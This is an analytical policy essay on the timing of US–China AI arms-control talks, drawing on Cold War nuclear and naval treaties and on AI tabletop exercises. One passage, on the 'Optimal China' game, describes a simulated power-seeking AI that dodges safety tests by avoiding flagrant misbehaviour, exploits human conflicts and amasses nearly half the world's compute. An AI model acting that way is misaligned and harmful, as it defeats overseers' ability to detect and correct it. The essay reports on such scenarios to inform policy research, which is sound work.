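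## What arms control history shows about waiting

The disputes over rare earths and DeepSeek are too recent to show how waiting turns out in the long run, but naval and nuclear arms control offers older cases with known results. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for atomic control in 1946 and built its own bomb. China refused a test ban in 1963 and built its own bomb too. Japan, by contrast, accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals in 1922, and the Soviet Union sought limits in the 1980s on a technology in which it was behind.

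### The Soviet Union from the Baruch Plan to SALT I

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to dispose of them once an international authority had working controls over the dangerous stages of atomic production everywhere. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission. The United States had a reason to make the offer early, because its lead was expected to be short. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime research, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. Baruch added his own demand that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, as recounted by OSTI, the US government's office for scientific information.

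The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He called for a ban on making and using atomic weapons and for the destruction of existing ones, according to a telegram that month from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. Under his plan, the United States would have disarmed first and relied on controls that did not yet exist.

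Stalin did not wait for diplomacy before pursuing a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, notes that he launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But after a scientific adviser complained privately that Soviet delegates seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification, Stalin agreed in November to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal. The commission backed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented them from going further.

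Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin had understood that President Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, no deal in 1946 would have been acceptable to both sides, so the Soviet Union was not postponing one it wanted. It used the talks to limit what the United States could gain politically from its nuclear monopoly, and kept building its own bomb. A French adviser at the talks doubted that they were hopeless. He recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union had proposed an agreement in 1947 that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

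The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, which ended the American monopoly but did not bring an agreement. In the 2021 article *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu, a security scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, calls the whole period up to 1972 an unconstrained arms race. During that time the two countries came very close to nuclear war over Cuba, and false alarms nearly started one. Because both countries survived, it is easy to overlook how much risk they took while they waited.

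The earliest nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union did not depend on parity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but a hotline and a partial test ban followed within a year. The United States was still far ahead in missiles at the time. A shared scare seems to have been enough for modest measures, much as the AI incidents of 2026 preceded the agreement on an incident channel.

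Limits on the weapons themselves took longer. In 1967 the Soviet Union turned down an American offer to negotiate limits on missile defence because, in Wu's judgement, it was not yet ready. By the time they signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) in 1972, the Soviet Union had more offensive missiles than the United States and was adding about 200 a year, while the Americans had no plans to add any. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 land- and submarine-based missiles and the United States 1,710. A companion treaty barred both from defending their whole territory against missiles.

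The Soviet Union, which had trailed in 1946, now had a 37% advantage on paper. The terms were more even than that figure suggests, because SALT I left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, and did not count warheads. Wu describes the bargain as American restraint on defence in exchange for Soviet restraint on offence, and adds that Congress had no plans to pay for a large defensive system anyway. The Soviet Union therefore got a good deal for slowing a build-up that was already under way, since the United States gave up something it probably would not have built.

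The next negotiation ended the numerical advantage. Senator Henry Jackson was furious about the unequal totals and had the Senate require equality in any future agreement. To win his support, President Nixon purged the government's arms control agency, which lost about a quarter of its staff in seven months. In 1974 the two countries agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

President Carter set aside even the 1974 terms to seek deeper cuts, and his negotiators finished SALT II only near the end of his term. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Wu blames the delay on the new administration's reluctance to inherit a Republican agreement and on the rivalry Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski felt with Henry Kissinger. A trailing country deciding whether to wait should allow for the chance that a change of government will end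 the current offer.

### The weapon that SALT I left out

SALT I set no limit on multiple warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. When the talks began, the United States had finished flight-testing these warheads, and the Soviet Union was about to start.

Nixon's officials drew up four negotiating plans, one of which included a ban on multiple warheads. According to Wu, Kissinger preferred a plan without the ban but wanted to protect Nixon from criticism by supporters of disarmament. He suggested proposing stricter plans first, with a demand for on-site inspections that he knew the Soviet Union would refuse. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks moved on to the plan Kissinger wanted. Neither government intended to give up the technology, so the ban may have had little chance in any case.

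In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building an air defence system near Leningrad, and American intelligence could not tell whether it was meant to stop missiles. The United States developed multiple warheads partly to get through this system, and assigned more than 100 extra warheads to it and to Moscow's missile defences. By the time the United States established that the Leningrad system could not stop missiles, the American military did not want to give up its new warheads. A rival may therefore continue responding to a secret build-up long after it learns the truth.

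The exemption turned out badly for the United States. Soviet missiles were larger, and the biggest could carry seven times the payload of the main American one. As the Soviet Union made its missiles more accurate and gave them multiple warheads too, American officials began to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. They spent much of the next two decades trying to negotiate the heavy missiles away. The 1991 START I treaty halved the number of the largest type. START II would have eliminated all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never came into force.

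AI negotiators could repeat this mistake by limiting training runs but not the use of chips for research, where the United States has the advantage. If Chinese computing power later caught up, the United States might regret the omission too.

### China, India and a cut-off date

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but all three could still test underground. China, which had never tested a weapon, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. The complaint had some basis, because a first test is much easier to carry out above ground. Wu agrees that the treaty placed no real restriction on American or Soviet weapons development.

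China exploded its first nuclear device in the atmosphere in October 1964, 14 months after the other countries signed the test ban. Its government had taken a serious risk, since American officials had considered attacking its nuclear sites and President Kennedy had his envoy sound out Moscow about joint action. If an attack had gone ahead, historians might now cite China's refusal to sign as a case where waiting failed.

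China benefited from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because of a test it had carried out for other reasons. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so 26 months before that date, so it qualified even though it had taken no part in the negotiations. It joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, which allowed it to keep its weapons. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, two months after its own last test. Gill and Medeiros note in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China had attacked both treaties for years before it signed them.

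India, by contrast, tested too late to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state. It signed the 1963 test ban at once and took part in the treaty negotiations, but it did not test a device until May 1974, over seven years after the treaty's cut-off date. It refused to join as a country without nuclear weapons and has stayed outside the treaty. Supplier countries restricted their nuclear trade with India for decades, until they agreed an exemption in 2008. India now has a nuclear arsenal, but the treaty still does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state.

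India has held out against the Non-Proliferation Treaty for longer than China did, so patience cannot explain why the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. China had shown that it could build nuclear weapons before the treaty set who could keep them. So a trailing country that wants to demonstrate a capability before it negotiates has to consider when other governments might write the rules without it.

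An AI treaty could draw a similar line, letting countries that already train highly capable models continue under inspection and asking all others not to train them. China would probably qualify under any capability threshold the United States could realistically propose. Its position would be less secure if the treaty assigned rights by how much compute each country had on a certain date. India and other countries without leading models have more reason than China to worry about an early US-China treaty.

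China's long wait left it free to build, but neither treaty reduced the American arsenal. In 2019, more than half a century after its first nuclear test, China declined President Trump's proposal for three-way nuclear talks, arguing that the time for limits on numbers had not come because its arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) puts China's stockpile in the low 200s, against about 3,800 American warheads and nearly 4,500 Russian ones. Wu cites higher estimates of 350 in 2020 and perhaps 1,000 by 2030.

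### Japan's smaller fleet

Japan had the world's third-largest navy in 1921, behind those of Britain and the United States. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a halt to battleship construction and offered to scrap 30 American ships, some of them unfinished. He also proposed a fixed ratio between the fleets, with Japan having six tons of battleships and similar large warships for every ten tons that the United States and Britain each had. Japan's negotiators asked for seven tons, which its naval planners thought it needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

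The Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency, describes how Herbert Yardley and his staff broke the Japanese delegation's cipher. The cables showed that Tokyo would accept a 10:6 ratio with the United States if it had to. Hughes held firm, and Japan accepted a final ratio of 5:5:3.

The effect of the codebreaking is uncertain. The NSA says it helped the negotiators push Japan to the least it would accept, but also that some translations arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. Hughes barely changed his plan during the conference, so the cables may mainly have given him the confidence to stick to it.

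The treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of these ships and the United States 525,000. At a ratio of seven to ten, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. Japan probably lost at most this much tonnage because of the leaked instructions, though its naval planners thought the difference might decide a war.

Japan also gained a good deal by signing. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. Japan avoided a shipbuilding race with a much richer country. As with missile defence in 1972, the United States could concede more easily because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

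The Washington Naval Treaty took three months to negotiate, whereas the Soviet Union took 26 years to get from the Baruch Plan to SALT I. Japan could leave the treaty with two years' notice. It gave that notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in 1936, as the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence --this week in history. Nov 1921* also records. Japan then built the largest battleships in the world, but the United States built far more ships overall.

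China could find some encouragement in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because Japan obtained real limits on a stronger country without first catching up. The United States might be more cautious because Japan left the naval treaty system in 1936, which illustrated the commitment problem that a country can't guarantee it will keep to an agreement later.

### The Soviet campaign against missile defence

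In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that aimed to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had many more land-based missiles than it needed to deter an attack, but it was behind in the technologies SDI would use. It feared that a working shield would leave it unable to retaliate. It therefore refused for several years to settle any other arms control issue unless the United States restricted SDI.

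Among other things, it delayed a treaty on medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, in the late 1970s. In 1979, NATO announced that it would negotiate over these missiles while preparing to deploy American ones. In 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Soviet leaders refused to destroy weapons they already had in exchange for the cancellation of weapons that had not yet arrived. The American missiles reached West Germany at the end of 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

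Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and made several concessions. He stopped insisting that British and French missiles count towards the American total, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 he proposed halving all strategic weapons. He and Reagan nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they disagreed over SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev wanted SDI tests confined to the laboratory, while Reagan wanted to carry out any test that the 1972 treaty on missile defence permitted. Neither gave way, and the summit ended without an agreement.

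In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to the US Strategic Defense Initiative. He later agreed to eliminate the Oka, a newly deployed shorter-range missile, as well (National Security Archive, 2019). NATO's foreign ministers approved the plan that summer (US State Department, *Milestones*), and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

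The Soviet Union thus accepted roughly what it had turned down in 1981. In the six years between, it first tried to negotiate from strength in Europe, where it had far more missiles of this kind, and then tried to use its missiles to get limits on SDI. It gained neither better terms on missiles nor any new limit on missile defence by waiting.

Talks on long-range weapons also moved towards American terms. US negotiators objected to Gorbachev's proposal for equal percentage cuts because the Soviet Union had more warheads and would still have more after the cuts. The two sides settled on equal limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the START I treaty of 1991 was a victory for Washington's idea of a stable balance, rather than a compromise between the two countries' ideas.

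Gorbachev's decision to drop the link was still sensible. The INF Treaty removed American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. If he had held out for limits on SDI, he might have given up that treaty to stop the shield that Reagan had described, which the United States never built.

Russia later faced the problem again, with less leverage. When the United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. In the New START negotiations, Russia asked for limits on missile defence, and the United States refused. The treaty's preamble mentions the connection between offence and defence, but the treaty does not restrict American defences. Wu describes the years since 2002 as a time when the two powers were unequal and arms control declined.

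The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when Congress did not want to pay for a large system, and rejected them in 1986, when the president cared deeply about missile defence. The leading side's own plans may therefore matter more than the trailing side's demands. If so, China would find it very hard to get the United States to stop its largest training runs unless American leaders already had their own reasons to slow down. The calls for restraint from American AI companies in 2026 could provide such reasons, though the US government has not acted on them.

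China also has to decide whether to make an AI agreement depend on its other demands. At the first AI talks in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, American experts presented technical risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chip export controls. The talks of September 2026 left out those controls and produced the incident channel. China seems to have separated the issues, at least for now, as Gorbachev did in 1987. This has gained it a small agreement but no relief on chips.

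### How Chinese strategists read the record

The reports that Chinese strategists link Soviet concessions to Soviet decline come from Americans who favour a tough line on China, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations and Townhall. Chinese writing on the subject is more varied.

*The Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences wrote for Chinese officers, is a good source for official military thinking. Kulacki (2015) translates the main nuclear passages of its 2013 edition in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*. The book credits arms control with reducing military spending and the risk of nuclear war, but also describes it as a way for large nuclear powers to protect their superiority and weaken their opponents.

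The book advises China to develop its nuclear forces first, so that it can gain the initiative in later negotiations. It states that "actual nuclear strength is the foundation for conducting struggle" over arms control, and that China's strength was still comparatively weak. China should not act hastily if the time is not ripe or the opponent's motives are unclear. The book also recommends keeping opponents uncertain about the size of China's arsenal, because uncertainty makes a small force a better deterrent. Inspections would reduce that uncertainty, which gives a weaker country another reason to delay.

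Distrust has grown since then. Hiim and Trøan, Norwegian researchers who studied a decade of Chinese assessments, found that many strategists saw American proposals for nuclear talks as a trap to lock in US superiority. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reported a view often heard in Beijing that Russia and the United States had both secretly prepared a way out of the INF Treaty. Someone who believes this would expect a rival to break an AI agreement too, and would want to be strong before signing one.

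Other Chinese authors view the same history much more favorably. *美国退出《中导条约》的动因与影响浅析* (Guo, 2019) calls the INF Treaty a milestone in arms control and a pillar of global stability. Guo, who directs arms control research at a leading Chinese institute, regrets the treaty's collapse even though the treaty required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Wu thinks the agreements steadied relations between the superpowers, and that the talks were valuable even when they produced nothing. *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, by Ge, recommends similar measures between China and the United States. Ge, a Chinese military officer, thinks each side's concessions should be roughly equal.

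Wu agrees that China is unlikely to accept substantial limits soon, but wants it to use the time to draft the agreements it would like to see, study how to check compliance, and fit its weapons programmes to the terms it hopes to get. It could also publish the approximate number of its warheads. Wu warns against copying US–Russian inspections, because China's smaller force depends on staying hidden. He sees both building weapons and limiting them as ways to serve the national interest, and thinks China should overcome its fear of arms limits.

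The claim that concessions hastened the Soviet decline has weak historical support. The Soviet economy was already struggling under its military spending when Gorbachev made his largest concessions, and he wanted to ease that burden. The decline probably did more to cause the concessions than the reverse. The belief could still affect AI talks, because a Chinese official who holds it will expect an early concession to lead to demands for more, and will want a stronger position before making one.

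Beijing attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban for years and then signed both, which suggests that it can change its mind as its interests change. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) expected China's interests to align with arms control over time, because rivalry with the United States would last and neither country would want it to get out of control. None of these writers was discussing limits on advanced AI, so their work is better evidence of how Chinese strategists approach negotiations in general than of what Beijing would accept.

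### How far the cases apply to AI

The cases differ greatly in how long the trailing side waited and in what the leading side eventually gave up.

| Trailing side and issue | First offer or demand | Outcome | What the leading side gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, nuclear weapons | 1946 | SALT I in 1972 | Higher missile totals and a nationwide defence, but not multiple warheads |
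| China, nuclear tests | 1963 | Signed a complete ban in 1996 | Its own future tests |
| China, right to nuclear weapons | 1968 | Joined the treaty in 1992 | Nothing new |
| India, right to nuclear weapons | 1968 | Still outside the treaty | Nothing |
| Japan, battleships | 1921 | Treaty in 1922 | Planned and existing ships, and new Pacific bases |
| Soviet Union, missile defence | 1983 | Dropped the link in 1987 | Nothing |

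In these six examples, the countries that waited longest did not win the largest concessions. Japan got more restraint from the United States in three months than China got from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 24 years. But six examples are too few to establish a rule, and the countries differed in many ways besides timing.

The Soviet Union and China are famous examples of waiting because both succeeded in building the bomb, so they are not a fair sample of countries that tried to become stronger before negotiating. Iraq also tried to build up its nuclear capability, and Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003 without ever testing a device. Waiting would look riskier if all such countries were included. Agreements that limit arms are rare, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have pointed out, so the cases that ended in a treaty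 are unusual too.

Missiles and battleships were much easier to count than AI capability is to measure, yet governments still made large mistakes. In 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961. By September 1961 satellites had shown that it had 10 to 25, according to Wu, and some later counts are lower still. Once satellites could find missile silos, the two sides could negotiate with very little trust. The Soviet Union provided no data during SALT I, and the talks relied entirely on American figures. When an American general displayed a map of Soviet missile sites, his Soviet counterpart privately asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not allowed to see that information. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show how capable the models inside are.

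Nuclear weapons also keep their value in a way that AI models may not. A bomb from 1964 could still destroy a city decades later. China decided that it needed only enough weapons to retaliate, which it could do with an arsenal a small fraction of the size of America's, and further American building did not take that ability away. An impressive AI model may be outdated within a year, so a country that puts off negotiating until it has demonstrated one has to negotiate quickly afterward or keep producing better models, which takes compute.

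The other large difference is how long a country that is behind can wait. China tested a nuclear device 14 months after the test ban, and the Soviet Union tested one three years after the Baruch Plan. Waits of that length might still be possible with AI, but the 26 years the Soviet Union waited for limits on American missiles would be too long if even the slower forecasts of AI progress are roughly right.

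Despite these differences, the history seems to show that waiting helped when the trailing country was close to a capability its rival could not take away and acquired it before others had settled the rules. Waiting did not help the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when its relative position was weakening and it wanted the United States to give up a technology that the president valued.

China's AI models already give it a strong claim to help write the rules, so it would gain little there by waiting. Giving its chip industry time to grow is a better reason to wait, but China's position differs from the Soviet Union's before SALT I. The Soviet Union got favourable missile limits when it was adding 200 missiles a year and the United States was adding none, whereas the United States is now building AI chips faster than China.

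## What tabletop exercises show

Arms control history has no case of two governments trying to halt a technology that might overtake them both within months, so researchers have acted out such negotiations in tabletop exercises. Participants play governments, companies or AI systems in an imagined crisis and see where their decisions lead. The designers can combine a large compute gap, secret models and a short deadline. But they also choose many of the facts that decide the outcome, so exercises are better at showing how talks might fail than how often they would.

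### Two games about a pause

The two exercises that most closely resemble China's choice come from the AI Futures Project. Both build on *AI 2027*, the project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, Ω Labs' announcement for a community-run session, describes the format. Players take the roles of the US government, a leading AI company's managers and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an action's result is uncertain. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls that playing the AI also began with rolling dice.

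In one game, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The scenario resembled the project's proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The pause held and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even its economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

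In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one. It considered both a catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else, including the AI companies and Europe, behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China did not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The main AI in "Optimal China" sought power but observed some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. It was also very persuasive and took advantage of conflicts between humans. At one point, a single model had nearly half of the world's compute. Missile strikes later destroyed much of the global stock, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important because each month's output became a larger share of the total.

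### What the contrast says about leverage

One person who played both games concluded that China has much less leverage than the United States to bring about a pause. If talks fail, the United States expects to win the race, with some risk that AI takes over. China faces the same risk but expects to lose. China will therefore accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future, while the United States can reject a Chinese offer and still have an alternative it likes. In "Optimal China", even if Beijing led the world in safety and devoted all its efforts to closing the compute gap, it could still have nothing to offer a leading side that didn't care about the danger.

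This argument is convincing for a leading side that really is indifferent, but the two games differed in more than who asked for the pause. The leading side feared an AI takeover in one game but not in "Optimal China". A leader that sees little danger has reason to refuse an equal agreement, so the leading side in that game might have refused a pause whoever proposed it.

A third game, with a worried China and a moderately worried United States, would better test whether it matters which country asks for an agreement. It would also be closer to the situation in late 2026, when Washington has catastrophic risk on its agenda but has not accepted any limit on development. So the script may have been right about how Washington would act, even if it was wrong about how worried Washington would be.

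Brazil's refusal is weaker evidence. If the AI Futures Project followed the same rule as Ω Labs, the facilitator spoke for Brazil, so the refusal was one person's guess about what a government would do.

### A late start

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks China could have played more aggressively. It might have done better by pressing hard for a deal in the opening turns, before the leading American company pulled so far ahead.

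However, even the first turn came late, about nine months before superintelligence, which is three to nine turns in the Ω Labs format. That was too little time for China to build a chip industry, or to do the several years of work needed to make inspections acceptable to its own military. It was also too late for China to offer a deal while the United States was still unsure that it would win.

"Optimal China" therefore tested a late start and provides little evidence about an early one. Three years before superintelligence, American officials might be less confident of winning, which should make them more willing to negotiate, but they might also see less danger, which should make them less willing. The game cannot show which effect would be stronger.

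### Early and late talks in Intelligence Rising

A different game, Intelligence Rising, covers a longer imagined period. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 sessions that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to 12 players, in four teams that represented two governments and two technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the other teams are doing. It can also keep its choices secret. Research eventually leads to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

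Races often ended in negotiations, but the teams were short of time and usually failed to find terms both governments could accept. Hurried agreements often broke down, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the last minutes of the game.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly. In those games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with a strong research programme still cheated.

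Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the chances of a good outcome were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and eventually signed a treaty with strict verification. Some players paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and their games often went better. But no team that was ready to deploy such a system held it back because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that choice. This is probably the most useful finding for a government deciding when to seek an agreement, because it suggests that restraint is much easier to agree on before anyone has the system.

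The exercises don't prove that starting early caused the better results. Groups that began building trust in the first turns may have contained more cooperative people, who would have done better whenever they started. The evidence also comes mainly from the facilitators' recollections, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

In the games, acting early also had two weaknesses. Governments sometimes took strong safety measures at the start and then lost interest. And when the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other countries could usually no longer rely on earlier agreements. An early agreement has to survive more elections. A randomly chosen three-year period has a 75% chance of including a US presidential election, compared with about 19% for a nine-month period.

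The trailing side in Intelligence Rising often had considerable power. In quite a few games, it attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories because it needed compute. This set American companies back, but disruptions to the chip supply generally increased mistrust and slowed AI without stopping it. Sometimes the side that was behind in AI was ahead in hacking and stole its rival's research, which could lead to either conflict or negotiations.

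These games suggest that a trailing side can gain leverage late in a race, but that this leverage is very dangerous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war as they ran the exercise. They now think a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each state's autonomy, whoever gets the most advanced AI first. Fear of losing that autonomy drove many of the attacks, so an earlier promise to protect it might have prevented some of them.

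### How Washington might respond

RAND's "Day After" exercises examine the American side in more detail. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. They discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed and discuss it again. Nobody plays China, so the exercises cannot produce an agreement, but they indicate how an American government might react to events that could lead to one.

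*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents did it and are spreading around the world. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

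The players' attitudes towards China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They didn't think they could both pre-empt China and work with it.

A serious accident could therefore create an opportunity for an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but only once Washington was satisfied that China had not caused it. During the first week, a Chinese offer of talks might look like an attempt to avoid blame. A country that hopes to negotiate after an accident should arrange beforehand how it would share evidence. The incident channel of September 2026 could be used for this if the two governments decide what to report through it.

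A companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China tries to catch up. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

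The players disagreed about what to do. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left.

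This suggests that building up strength before negotiating is risky for the trailing side. News of a Chinese crash programme could push Washington towards a deal or sabotage, depending on whose view of the danger prevailed, and Beijing would have little control over the outcome. Sabotage would become more likely if Beijing waited until American officials were sure that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage.

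### How far to trust the results

Two games are too few to show that it matters which country proposes a pause. If half of all games ended in a deal no matter who proposed it, then in a quarter of pairs of games with one proposal from each country, the American proposal would succeed and the Chinese one would fail, as happened here.

A single player can also change the course of a game. In an AI crisis simulation at Georgia Tech, players learned that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading in Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability worldwide. The simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, said no one could have predicted this.

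Many players also know what the designers think. Ω Labs recommends reading *AI 2027* before the session, so players who read it will know how the scenario's creators expect a race to end. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game and co-wrote the paper about its sessions. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. At least 39 of their 43 games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Such players may be unusually ready to believe that a pause is necessary.

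They were also mostly Western. Of the 35 games played in person, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as careful, consistent and at least as serious about safety as the American one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that many players were much more comfortable playing Western roles. These portrayals are therefore better evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government than of what it would do.

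The script also strongly affects the outcome. Designers decide how quickly AI improves, and so how long governments have to negotiate. The creators of Intelligence Rising deliberately made progress faster than they expected, then found that the faster pace was surprisingly close to reality. The AI in "Optimal China" may have been more persuasive than a real one would be, which would have exaggerated the damage from the late start.

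Newer exercises have more participants but address other questions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND sessions with 119 people about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise would give a better idea of the risks China runs by waiting, but not of its chances of getting a deal.

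### A better test of timing

A more informative experiment would start the same scenario 36, 18 and 9 months before superintelligence and compare how often the governments reach a deal. The organisers would assign groups to starting dates at random, so that the more cooperative groups did not all start early. They would also define a deal in advance, for example as a limit on AI development that both governments sign, that includes a way to check compliance, and that lasts until the end of the game.

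Every version should have the same number of turns. Otherwise the longer versions would give players more chances to negotiate, which might by itself produce more deals. A session of three to four hours has room for six turns of 30 minutes. Each turn would represent six months in the longest version, three months in the middle one and six weeks in the shortest.

Players should not know how much time they have. CNAS points out that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, so real governments may be unable to tell whether it is nine months or three years away. The organisers could give players news and test results that fit the date and let them draw their own conclusions.

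The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose 20% of games that start late end in a deal and 50% of those that start early do. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each starting date is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 38.5

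Here 0.35 is the average of the two rates and 0.65 is one minus that average. Rounding up gives 39 runs per date, or 117 for all three dates. Detecting a smaller difference between the rates would take many more runs.

| Deals after a late start | Deals after an early start | Runs per starting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 20% | 60% | 23 |
| 20% | 70% | 15 |

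These numbers apply to a comparison of two dates chosen in advance. If the organisers wanted to compare all three pairs of dates without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm, they would need about 52 runs per date to detect a rise from 20% to 50%.

With six players in each game, 117 runs would take about 700 people, or fewer if some played more than once. This is a lot for one research group. The AI Futures Project's exercise had more than 200 participants, according to SHRM, an American human resources association. But RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations on advanced AI, so a large institute could run that many. Including Chinese officials or scholars would be harder than adding another hundred Western players, and probably more valuable.

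The same runs could also address the problem with the original two games. The briefing would make the American government seriously worried about losing control of AI in only half of the games at each date, and China would propose the pause in every game. If the proposal succeeded only when the United States was worried, the leading country's view of the danger would be the main obstacle. If it succeeded more often at 36 months whether or not the United States was worried, the case for asking early would have much stronger evidence.

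Judges who do not know the starting date should also score the terms of each deal, because an early start could produce more deals and still leave China with a smaller share of the benefits.

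## How the difficulty of verification changes over time

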